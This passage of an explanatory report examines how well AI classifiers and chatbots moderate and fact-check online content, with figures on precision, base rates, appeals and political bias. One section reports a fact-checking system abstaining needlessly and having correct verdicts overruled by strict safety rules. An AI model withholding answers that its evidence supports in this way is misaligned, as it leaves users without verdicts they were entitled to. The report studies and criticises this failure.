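A written definition should narrow these differences, and a test from August 2026 suggests by how much. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, gave four open models three definitions of extremism and had them search 200,000 documents from an LLM training dataset. The first was the UK government's. The second, from the researcher J.M. Berger, concerns the belief that one's group can survive or succeed only through hostile action against another. The third, from Alex Schmid, lists traits such as intolerance, fanaticism and a willingness to use political violence. The table shows how many documents each model flagged.

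| Model | UK government | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 587 | 1,356 | 1,058 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 519 | 373 | 680 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 315 | 367 | 329 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 195 | 301 | 205 |

Under the UK definition, Llama flagged three times as many documents as Gemma. The counts from the two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, were closer but still differed by more than half. The results also depended on the definition. Of the 301 documents Gemma flagged under Berger's definition, it flagged only 153 under the UK government's. Llama's results were also inconsistent. When Nikolaev and Mattheis prompted it to flag any document that met at least one of the three definitions, it flagged 1,262, fewer than under Berger's alone.

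Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 documents that Gemma had flagged and a second model, GPT-4o mini, had confirmed. Only ten were extremist: five of the ten chosen under the UK definition, three under Schmid's and two under Berger's. Six others were hate speech without an extremist message. Four were news reports about extremists or terrorism, and one argued against extremism. These last five are the clearest mistakes. The models detected the subject but missed the writer's purpose, which resembles the simple classifier's trouble with quotation.

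The other 15 are less clear. Mattheis looked for known extremist narratives, conspiracy theories and praise of extremist figures, criteria that don't quite match any of the three definitions. Under Berger's definition, verbal attacks are hostile acts, so a hateful rant could meet it and still fail Mattheis's test. In that case the model would have applied the definition as written, and the objection would be to the definition. Thirty documents and one reader are also too few for a reliable error rate. The flagging models were mid-sized, and the strongest systems available in late 2026 might do considerably better.

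### Why truth is harder than topic

A careful reader can often tell from a post alone that it praises a bomber, but checking how many ballots turned up in the trash requires outside evidence. A classifier trained only on posts labelled "false" has to rely on features that often accompany falsehood, such as capital letters, certain subjects or an excited tone. It may score well for a while, but it will miss a lie written in the style of a news agency and flag a true story told excitedly.

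An automated fact-checker therefore needs evidence from outside the post. It identifies the claims, searches for sources, assesses them, and gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post claiming that a new public-health study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years.

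The system must first split the post into claims it can check separately, such as that excess deaths rose and that the study shows vaccines caused the rise. The sources may support the first claim and refute the second, so the system also needs a way to decide which one the post is really making.

A search for the second claim might return a widely shared headline presenting the study as proof that opponents of vaccination were right. It might also return statements from epidemiologists and the journal that published the study, explaining that it established no such cause. Counting sources is a poor way to choose between them because a popular falsehood can appear on hundreds of pages.

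Zhang and colleagues' system, CoVer, uses an LLM to decide whether each source supports or refutes the claim. The LLM also scores the source from 0 to 1 on four criteria: how directly it addresses the claim; whether it concerns the same people, dates and numbers; how reliable it appears; and how much factual content it has. CoVer averages each source's four scores, then adds up the averages separately for the supporting and refuting sources. In this invented example, the system has found five copies of the headline.

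| Source | Position | Average mark | Number found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal's statement | Refutes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Epidemiologist's explanation | Refutes | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Copies of the headline | Supports | 0.35 | 5 | 1.75 |

The headline scores higher, 1.75 to 1.70, although every copy is weak. To prevent this, CoVer discards low-scoring sources before it accepts a claim, then checks whether the remaining ones establish the claim or merely repeat a rumour or a headline. The five copies would fail these checks, and CoVer would return "refuted".

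That is the right answer here, but CoVer would also have returned "refuted" if somebody had posted the claim an hour after the study appeared, before the journal or any epidemiologist had commented. The search would have found only the headline, the safeguard would have rejected it, and no source would have refuted the claim. CoVer's main version has only two possible answers, and it gives the negative one when evidence is insufficient. Facebook made a similar mistake when it listed the man-made origin of the virus as a falsehood. A filter that labelled posts because CoVer returned "refuted" would penalise people for posting claims before there was enough evidence to judge them.

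In test results from September 2026, CoVer was right about 86.0% of disputed posts from X. Zhang and colleagues took the correct answers from notes that users had written and rated. However, the correct answer was "refuted" for 81% of the posts in the collection, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored nearly as well. CoVer's balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of post equal weight, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the test had the same mix of posts as the whole collection, these figures imply that CoVer recognised about 99% of the posts it should have refuted but only about 30% of those it should have supported.

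### Where automated fact-checkers go wrong

Better searching would not fix every error. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues' *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system to find where the system failed. Some claims came from Wikipedia-based tests, and others were real claims that people had checked against the web. The system used the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, a small model that anyone can download.

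The researchers first gave the system small collections that contained the relevant evidence, which made the search easy. It found all the evidence it needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it gave the right verdict on only 81% and 74% of the claims in the two Wikipedia sets and 65% of those in the real-world set. Answering "refuted" to every real-world claim would have scored 66%.

Many of the errors were needless abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. The model abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, but the system's safety rules overruled it. One such rule rejected a verdict unless the model had also marked at least one passage as supporting it. On the real-world claims, these rules lowered accuracy by six points.

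One error involved the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a contradicting sentence and correctly explained that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". The safety rules detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information". A reviewer who read only the explanation would have thought the system was working.

When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with about 20 million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or plan its own searches did not recover the loss. Larger models may search and judge better, but whatever the model, strict safety rules that prevent unsupported verdicts also discard correct ones. In a separate test, ten models from eight families, the largest with 122 billion parameters,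 worked from identical evidence, and there were again seemingly needless abstentions and overruled verdicts.

The same study found that the model's verdicts were not always consistent, and consistency is what makes copy-matching so dependable. The researchers set the model to avoid random variation and ran the same 293 requests twice. It gave a different verdict on 20 of them, about 7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed. Other pairs of runs matched perfectly, and the researchers could not establish what caused the differences. Whether one of those 20 posts received a warning label would depend on which run the platform used.

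DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Searching the web helped the models moderately, while evidence selected by the researchers helped a great deal. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six grades, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. This is a demanding test, since professional fact-checkers often disagree over grades too.

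### Grok and Perplexity on X

The largest study of automated fact-checking in everyday use covers two chatbots on X, Grok (made by Elon Musk's company xAI) and its rival Perplexity. Users can tag either one under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed the English-language requests made between February and September 2025. The latest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Its sample and results differ from those in the version announced in February 2026. The newer figures below come from the summary in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

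| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the latest version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as another fact-checker did. Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42%, because the fact-checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often. A test that measures agreement with fact-checkers cannot show that a chatbot is better than they are, and scores this close are also weak evidence that it is worse. Grok might also disagree with a fact-checker because it misread the post, whereas two fact-checkers may differ over how much a missing detail matters.

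The February version reports a larger gap, and it may have measured something different. Its figure of 54.5% was for replies the Grok bot posted on X. Perplexity's bot scored 57.7%, and both were significantly below the fact-checkers' 64.0%. The researchers also tested versions of Grok through the programming interface that developers use to connect their own software to it. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and their agreement was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. So a model's test score may not describe the product the public uses, even when both have the same name.

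Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third. A user unhappy with one bot's answer therefore had a fair chance of getting a different one by tagging the other.

Wack and Warren found closer agreement in Grok's replies from January and February 2026. Perplexity's search model agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts they sampled from Grok and 80% of the "false" ones. These figures leave out claims that Perplexity could not resolve or on which Grok gave a mixed answer, so they are not directly comparable with the 52.6%. They suggest that much of the disagreement between such systems is about whether to give a clear verdict, which is also where human fact-checkers differ most.

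Among the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered a reply, Grok judged 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed answer on 20%, and declined to answer on only 2%. The median reply took 59 seconds. Only 30% of the replies named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence. These shares are approximate because an LLM sorted the replies, and it used "mixed" more often than the human coders did. Professional fact-checkers try to let readers retrace their reasoning, but readers could not do this for most of Grok's verdicts.

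Renault and colleagues also tested whether such verdicts change minds. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, LLM fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

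This influence is useful only when the verdict is right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that wrong or inconclusive LLM fact-checks also significantly changed people's trust in news. In that experiment, a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how well it reduced trust in false headlines, so the partisan reaction to Grok may have more to do with Grok than with chatbots in general.

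### Breaking news and other languages

Chatbots do best on claims that somebody has already investigated. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

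Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had less success that month when it tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini on false claims about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family. It used their programming interfaces and found chatbots repeating misinformation. Google replied that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims. If so, Gemini did better on its public website than through its programming interface, whereas Grok had done worse on X, though Gemini may also have had more published evidence to find by then.

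New posts about wars are especially hard to classify because false pictures spread before anybody has investigated them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found Grok inconsistent, particularly when users asked whether a video or picture was AI-generated. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok also sometimes missed manipulated material during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. In other cases it answered correctly and cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. These examples show that a chatbot's good answer may depend on a person having investigated first, but they can't show how often Grok was right, because ASL19 looked at replies that mentioned Factnameh.

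This matters most in languages with few fact-checkers. Factnameh is the only Persian-language organisation that has signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code. If it stopped publishing, Grok could still read Persian, but it would have fewer reliable sources to draw on.

Most tests provide little evidence about such languages. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that most requests were not in English, although English was the most common single language. Renault and colleagues' 1.5 million requests were all in English. Earlier research Bobek and colleagues cite found that the accuracy of LLM fact-checking varies by language, so a platform cannot assume a score measured in English will hold for Persian or Amharic.

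Even a fluent reader may be unable to classify a document without knowing the local politics. Four of the 30 documents Mattheis read were in English but concerned local politics outside Europe and North America. They contained partisan and hateful language, and the models had flagged them as extremist. Mattheis could not tell whether they were, because the documents didn't explain the local parties and disputes involved.

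## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

A classifier or an LLM scores each post, and the company has to decide how high a score must be before its software acts. This choice is difficult because violations are rare, so a filter can be right about 99% of the posts it checks and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. Its filter has a recall of 95%, so it flags 950 of the 1,000. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted posts, or 9,990 posts. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged posts break the rule, so the filter's precision is about 9%.

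The filter is still useful because it cuts the search from a million posts to about 11,000, and a flagged post is 87 times as likely to break the rule as one picked at random. But if the platform deletes everything the filter flags, it will delete more than ten permitted posts for every violation.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

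Here is the same filter at four base rates, again with a million posts.

| Base rate | Violating posts flagged | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

If a company tested this filter on a collection where half the posts broke the rule, it would think the filter almost perfect. Real platforms are usually nearer the third row. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and nudity 0.07% to 0.08%. Misinformation can be far more common in a narrower pool, such as Science Feedback's samples of widely viewed posts on disputed subjects, and a filter that searched only that pool would have much better precision.

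### What a higher threshold costs

In the table below, the second row is the main example and the others show invented results for the same filter at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 makes the filter flag about 9,000 fewer permitted posts but miss 150 more violations, so it flags 60 fewer permitted posts for each additional violation missed. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 makes the filter flag only three fewer permitted posts for each additional violation missed.

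The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to delete a permitted post. Of these four, 0.98 is best for someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad, 0.90 for someone who thinks it is ten times as bad, and 0.70 for someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad.

Statistics can't determine that ratio. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about how many news photographs they would be willing to delete to stop one recruitment film. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), argues that moderators will always make some mistakes, so people have to decide how many they can accept and which kind they prefer. The ratio also depends on what the platform does with flagged material, so a company can set a lower threshold for a warning label than for a deletion.

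### The Home Office's Islamic State classifier

In February 2018 the UK government announced a classifier for propaganda videos from Daesh (Islamic State). According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the tool could detect 94% of Daesh propaganda with "99.995% accuracy".

Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, but the announcement's example suggests something else. In that example, only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need a person to look at them. That is 0.005%, exactly the gap between 99.995% and 100%. So the 99.995% figure seems to be the share of ordinary videos that the classifier left alone, and the false-positive rate was 0.005%, or 200 times lower than in the main example.

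Even with that rate, we can't calculate the classifier's precision, because the announcement didn't say what share of videos are Daesh propaganda. Suppose the share is one in 10,000. Among a million videos, the classifier would catch 94 of the 100 propaganda videos and wrongly flag 50 others, for a precision of 65%. If the share is only one in a million, the classifier would have to scan 100 million videos to catch 94 propaganda videos, and it would wrongly flag 5,000 others, for a precision of under 2%.

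The number of false alarms also depends on the number of uploads. A site that receives 10,000 videos a day would get one false alarm every two days, which an employee could easily check. TikTok, which now receives about 400 million a day, would get 20,000 false alarms daily. The government meant the tool for smaller companies such as Vimeo, which would get fewer false alarms. Checking videos at upload also made sense because earlier research had found that a third of all links to Daesh propaganda spread within an hour of its release.

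The weaker part of the claim is the phrase "randomly selected". Hardly any randomly selected videos are news reports or documentaries containing Daesh footage, which are the videos a classifier is most likely to mistake for propaganda. If a million videos included 40 such reports and the tool flagged them all, it could still meet the advertised rate. The Home Office also didn't say whether the 94% came from videos outside the 1,000 or more used for training.

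### Meta's published mistakes

For years, platforms mostly published counts of what they had removed. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall. Facebook already used these measures internally but replied that ambiguous cases would complicate them, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

Meta has since become more open. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That implies a precision of 80% to 90% and hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day, not counting large spam attacks.

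Meta then turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. It reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025. Over the same period, in line with the trade-off in the threshold table, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this rise partly to users sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

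SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is a fair criticism of the figure, since a company that removes half as many posts at the same precision will make half as many mistakes, and Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policies. Whether acting on less content was an improvement depends on the value judgement behind the threshold.

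In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave actual precision figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%. In between, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period.

Meta also described its mistakes in the third quarter of 2025 as fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted. This is consistent with about one removal in ten being wrong, because most posts, such as holiday photographs and birthday wishes, are never candidates for removal, and including them makes the error rate look small. In the main example, the wrong flags are 91% of all flags but only 1% of all posts. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta itself counted more than 36.5 million mistakes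 on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together over 570,000 a day.

An overall figure can also hide a bad result in a small category. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If a company removed 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision and 10 million for terrorism with 40% precision, its overall precision would be 93%, even though 60% of its terrorism removals were mistakes. Meta measures precision for separate policies, but its headline figures combine them. The estimate for December 2024 also left out large spam attacks, so it may not be comparable with later ones.

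### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

A much worse figure, for terrorist content, comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. According to the Wired article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a document from December 2020 stated that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson said the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same 77% to human moderators, so it isn't clear whether the figure refers to errors by algorithms or by people.

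The figure most likely means that 77% of the flags were wrong, which is a precision of 23%. If Facebook had flagged 77% of all permitted Arabic posts, it would have been accusing most of its Arabic-speaking users of terrorism. Wired's description of the rate as "worse than a coin flip" is misleading, because flagging posts by coin flip gives a precision of only 0.1% when one post in 1,000 breaks the rule. The filter in the main example has a precision of 9%. A precision of 23% could be quite good for a filter that sends posts to competent reviewers, though it would be terrible for one that deletes them.

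Later evidence suggests that many removals in Arabic were wrong. Researchers examined almost 450 deleted Arabic-language Facebook posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine and concluded that more than half had not broken the platform's rules, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025). These posts concerned one conflict, so the result cannot confirm the 77% figure, which covered terrorist content across a region.

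### What the first harmonised European reports contain

The European Commission explains that the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common template, which is meant to make their reports easier to compare (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

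The first results are still very hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures in the first three columns below, which cover the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from the other three and is approximate because the companies rounded some of their figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
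| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

In TikTok's row, for example, a precision of 0.976 means about 25 wrong flags for every 1,000 violations that the software correctly flagged, and a recall of 0.938 means about 66 misses. An accuracy of 0.918 means that these roughly 91 mistakes were 8.2% of all verdicts, so there were about 1,110 verdicts. About 1,066 of them (the 1,000 correct flags and the 66 misses) concerned posts that broke the rules.

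TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads, so it cannot have measured these figures on ordinary uploads. In a set where 96% of uploads break the rules, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.96. TikTok's 0.976 is barely higher, and it does not show how often the software's flags would be correct on ordinary uploads.

Snapchat's reported precision of 0.94, recall of 0.95 and accuracy of 84% can't all describe the same posts. That precision and recall imply about 117 mistakes, counting both wrong flags and missed posts, for every 1,000 correct flags. Accuracy would then be nearly 90% even if the software had judged no other posts. Snapchat may have measured the three figures on different samples.

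Earlier announcements are also hard to reconcile with the new reports. TikTok (2025) advertised an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, six months before the 91.8% in the table. The company more likely changed what it was measuring than suddenly became much less accurate.

Companies must also break these figures down by language. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X did so, and X covered just seven languages. The rule applies to the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic, so even full compliance would not have produced the figures needed to test the leaked claim.

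### Why the share found by software is no guide

Companies still advertise figures like Zuckerberg's 99 percent, the share of removed material that software found first. TikTok's figure was 99.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

This share can rise as a filter gets worse. Suppose the platform in the main example deletes all 10,940 flagged posts, and users report 20 of the 50 violations the filter missed, which reviewers then delete. Software found 99.8% of the removed posts, although 91% of its flags were wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the filter flags 1,799 posts and misses 200 violations. If users again report two-fifths of the missed violations, software's share falls to 96%, while precision rises from 9% to 44%. A company that rewarded its engineers for raising the share would encourage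 them to delete more permitted posts.

### Measuring error through appeals

Appeals are the easiest way for a company to get evidence about its mistakes, because users find the mistakes for it. The figures below come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and cover two kinds of action on Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025.

| | Removed under the rule on dangerous individuals and organisations | Shown to fewer people after a fact-check |
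|---|---|---|
| Posts affected | 511,211 | 8,982,386 |
| Appeals | 86,075 | 207,579 |
| Decisions reversed | 35,083 | 9,303 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 41% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of posts affected | 7% | 0.1% |

If everyone with a good case appealed, about 7% of the removals under the rule on dangerous organisations were wrong. If the users who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the figure was 41%. The true rate is probably between these, a range too wide to be much use. Both figures are also approximate because some of the appeals concerned removals from earlier periods.

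Only about 2% of users in the misinformation column appealed, compared with 17% in the other column, so its far better figures don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. People have less reason to complain when their post merely reaches fewer readers. A failed appeal also doesn't prove that the fact-check was right.

X reported granting 450, or 10%, of the 4,351 appeals it received in the EU in 2025 under its policy on violent and hateful entities. That is a quarter of Facebook's rate for a similar rule. X may have made fewer mistakes, attracted weaker appeals or been less willing to admit errors, and the figures fit all three. Maynard calculated from the largest platforms' DSA reports that they together reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025.

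Meta also publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta warns that it reverses some actions that weren't errors and leaves some errors in place. A high share for a language could therefore mean that the software made more mistakes in that language or that its speakers were more likely to appeal.

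Changes over time are more informative. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals hardly changed, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. That is good reason to suspect Meta had begun removing more permitted posts, although nobody could calculate its precision from the appeals.

Users can reveal violations that a filter missed by reporting a post and appealing if the platform leaves it up, whereas people whose posts were deleted can't. Facebook received 1.9 million such appeals about ordinary posts in the same six months and removed the post in about 10% of them. These appeals cover only posts that somebody saw and objected to, and members of a closed extremist group are unlikely to report one another.

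### Outside dispute bodies

With a dispute body, at least someone outside the company makes the second decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff could review the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, including 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up.

The centre overturned 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations, but none of the 12 removals for misinformation. These numbers are far too small to establish an error rate, but they are consistent with the Facebook appeals, where users also won much more often under the rule on dangerous organisations.

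The centre ruled for the user by default in 72% of its decisions because the platform didn't supply the content. Including those cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but they don't show whether the platforms had been right. Excluding them could also skew the rate, since platforms may find some kinds of case easier to supply than others. Users also have to know that the centre exists, and they waited an average of 65 days for a decision, so those who use it are probably unusually determined or unusually sure of their case.

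### Judging a random sample again

A better method is to take a random sample of posts and have people judge them again without knowing the first verdict. A random sample includes posts from users who would never appeal, and hiding the verdict stops the new judges from deferring to it.

Meta uses a similar method to produce its precision figures. Staff label random samples of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The company doesn't mention hiding the original verdict from them. That would be hard when the sample contains only removed posts, because anyone who knew how it was chosen would know the verdict. Mixing in posts that stayed up would solve this problem.

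A sample of removed posts measures precision but not recall, which is much harder to measure. In the main example, only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged posts break the rule, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would most likely contain none of them. If the new judges wrongly condemned 1% of permitted posts, they would count about 100 permitted posts in the sample as missed violations, and the filter's recall would seem close to zero. A company can reduce the problem by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, but it may then overlook violations to which the filter gave a very low score.

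Outsiders can rarely draw a proper sample, because deleted posts are no longer public. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and Davy suggests they could use this right to examine the companies' internal measurements.

Even in a perfect sample, someone has to decide which posts break the rule, so the measured error rate depends partly on who judges and how the company has trained them. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates of how much nudity and graphic violence people saw rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta said this was largely because it had changed its reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

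## Testing the filter for political bias

Comparing how often a filter makes mistakes about each party's supporters is a better test of political bias than counting how many of their posts it deletes. People will accuse a platform of bias if it deletes more posts from one group than from the other, but those counts alone can't show whether the filter is biased, because the two groups may not post the same things.

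### Unequal flagging and unequal error

Suppose 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's are false. In both groups, a filter catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 200 | 100 |
| False posts flagged | 180 | 90 |
| True posts flagged | 16 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 196 | 108 |
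| Precision | 92% | 83% |

The filter flags posts in group A almost twice as often as posts in the other group, but in both groups it wrongly flags 2% of true posts and misses 10% of false ones.

To flag equal numbers of posts from both groups, the platform would have to set a different threshold for each. It could raise the threshold for group A until the filter flagged only 108 of A's posts. Even if all 108 flags were correct, the filter would miss 92 of A's 200 false posts, or 46%, compared with 10% of B's. Or it could lower the threshold for group B until the filter flagged 196 of B's posts. Group B has only 100 false posts, so at least 96 of those flags would be wrong. Under either policy, whether a post was flagged would depend partly on its author's politics, which is what most people mean by bias.

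Group B can still reasonably object to the original filter, because 17% of its flagged posts are true, compared with 8% of group A's. Precision falls with the base rate, so a filter that treats both groups alike will be less precise for the group that breaks the rule less often, unless it never flags a true post. People who want equal treatment therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

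The test can also miss bias in the labels. Suppose only 100 of group A's 1,000 posts are false, but labellers who dislike A's opinions have marked another 100 true posts as false. A filter trained on these labels flags 90 of the 100 false posts, 90 of the 100 mislabelled ones and 16 of the other 800. A company that tested the filter against the same labels would get the table above and conclude that the error rates were equal. In fact, the filter would be wrongly flagging 106 of A's 900 true posts, or nearly 12%, compared with 2% of B's.

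More calculations with the same labels would never reveal this problem. New reviewers have to judge the posts again, and they should include people who share A's politics. The problem is realistic because labellers' politics affect how they judge offensive language.

### Suspensions after the 2020 US election

Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study of Twitter that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half using #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

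The researchers also looked at the news these users had shared in the month before the election. They chose the 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news sites with the most traffic in their data, and eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. To guard against political bias among the fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of 970 laypeople, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* Based on the laypeople's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters still shared far more of these links when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings.

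That last check is the strongest part of the study, because liberal bias can hardly explain a result based on Republicans' own judgements. The balanced group also gave fairly high ratings to two right-leaning papers, the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, as well as to the *New York Times*, so it was not simply marking down conservative journalism. Its lowest ratings went to sites such as Before It's News.

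A neutral policy against low-quality news would probably have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters than of Biden supporters, but Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis doesn't rule out bias by Twitter. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some users may have lost their accounts for inciting violence. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* summarises work by Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that users suspended around the 2020 election swore more and used more derogatory words. The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* also mentions bots as a factor.

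The similarity between the two ratios, 4 to 1 for low-quality links and 4.4 to 1 for suspensions, does not show that Twitter's treatment was about right, because one ratio compares numbers of links and the other compares shares of users. A neutral policy could have produced a suspension ratio of 2 to 1 or 10 to 1, depending on how many offences led to suspension. Evidence of bias would require comparing Trump and Biden supporters who behaved alike. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart from the study that labels political orientation "not a unique predictor of getting suspended". Other characteristics also predicted suspension, which makes the effect of politics hard to isolate.

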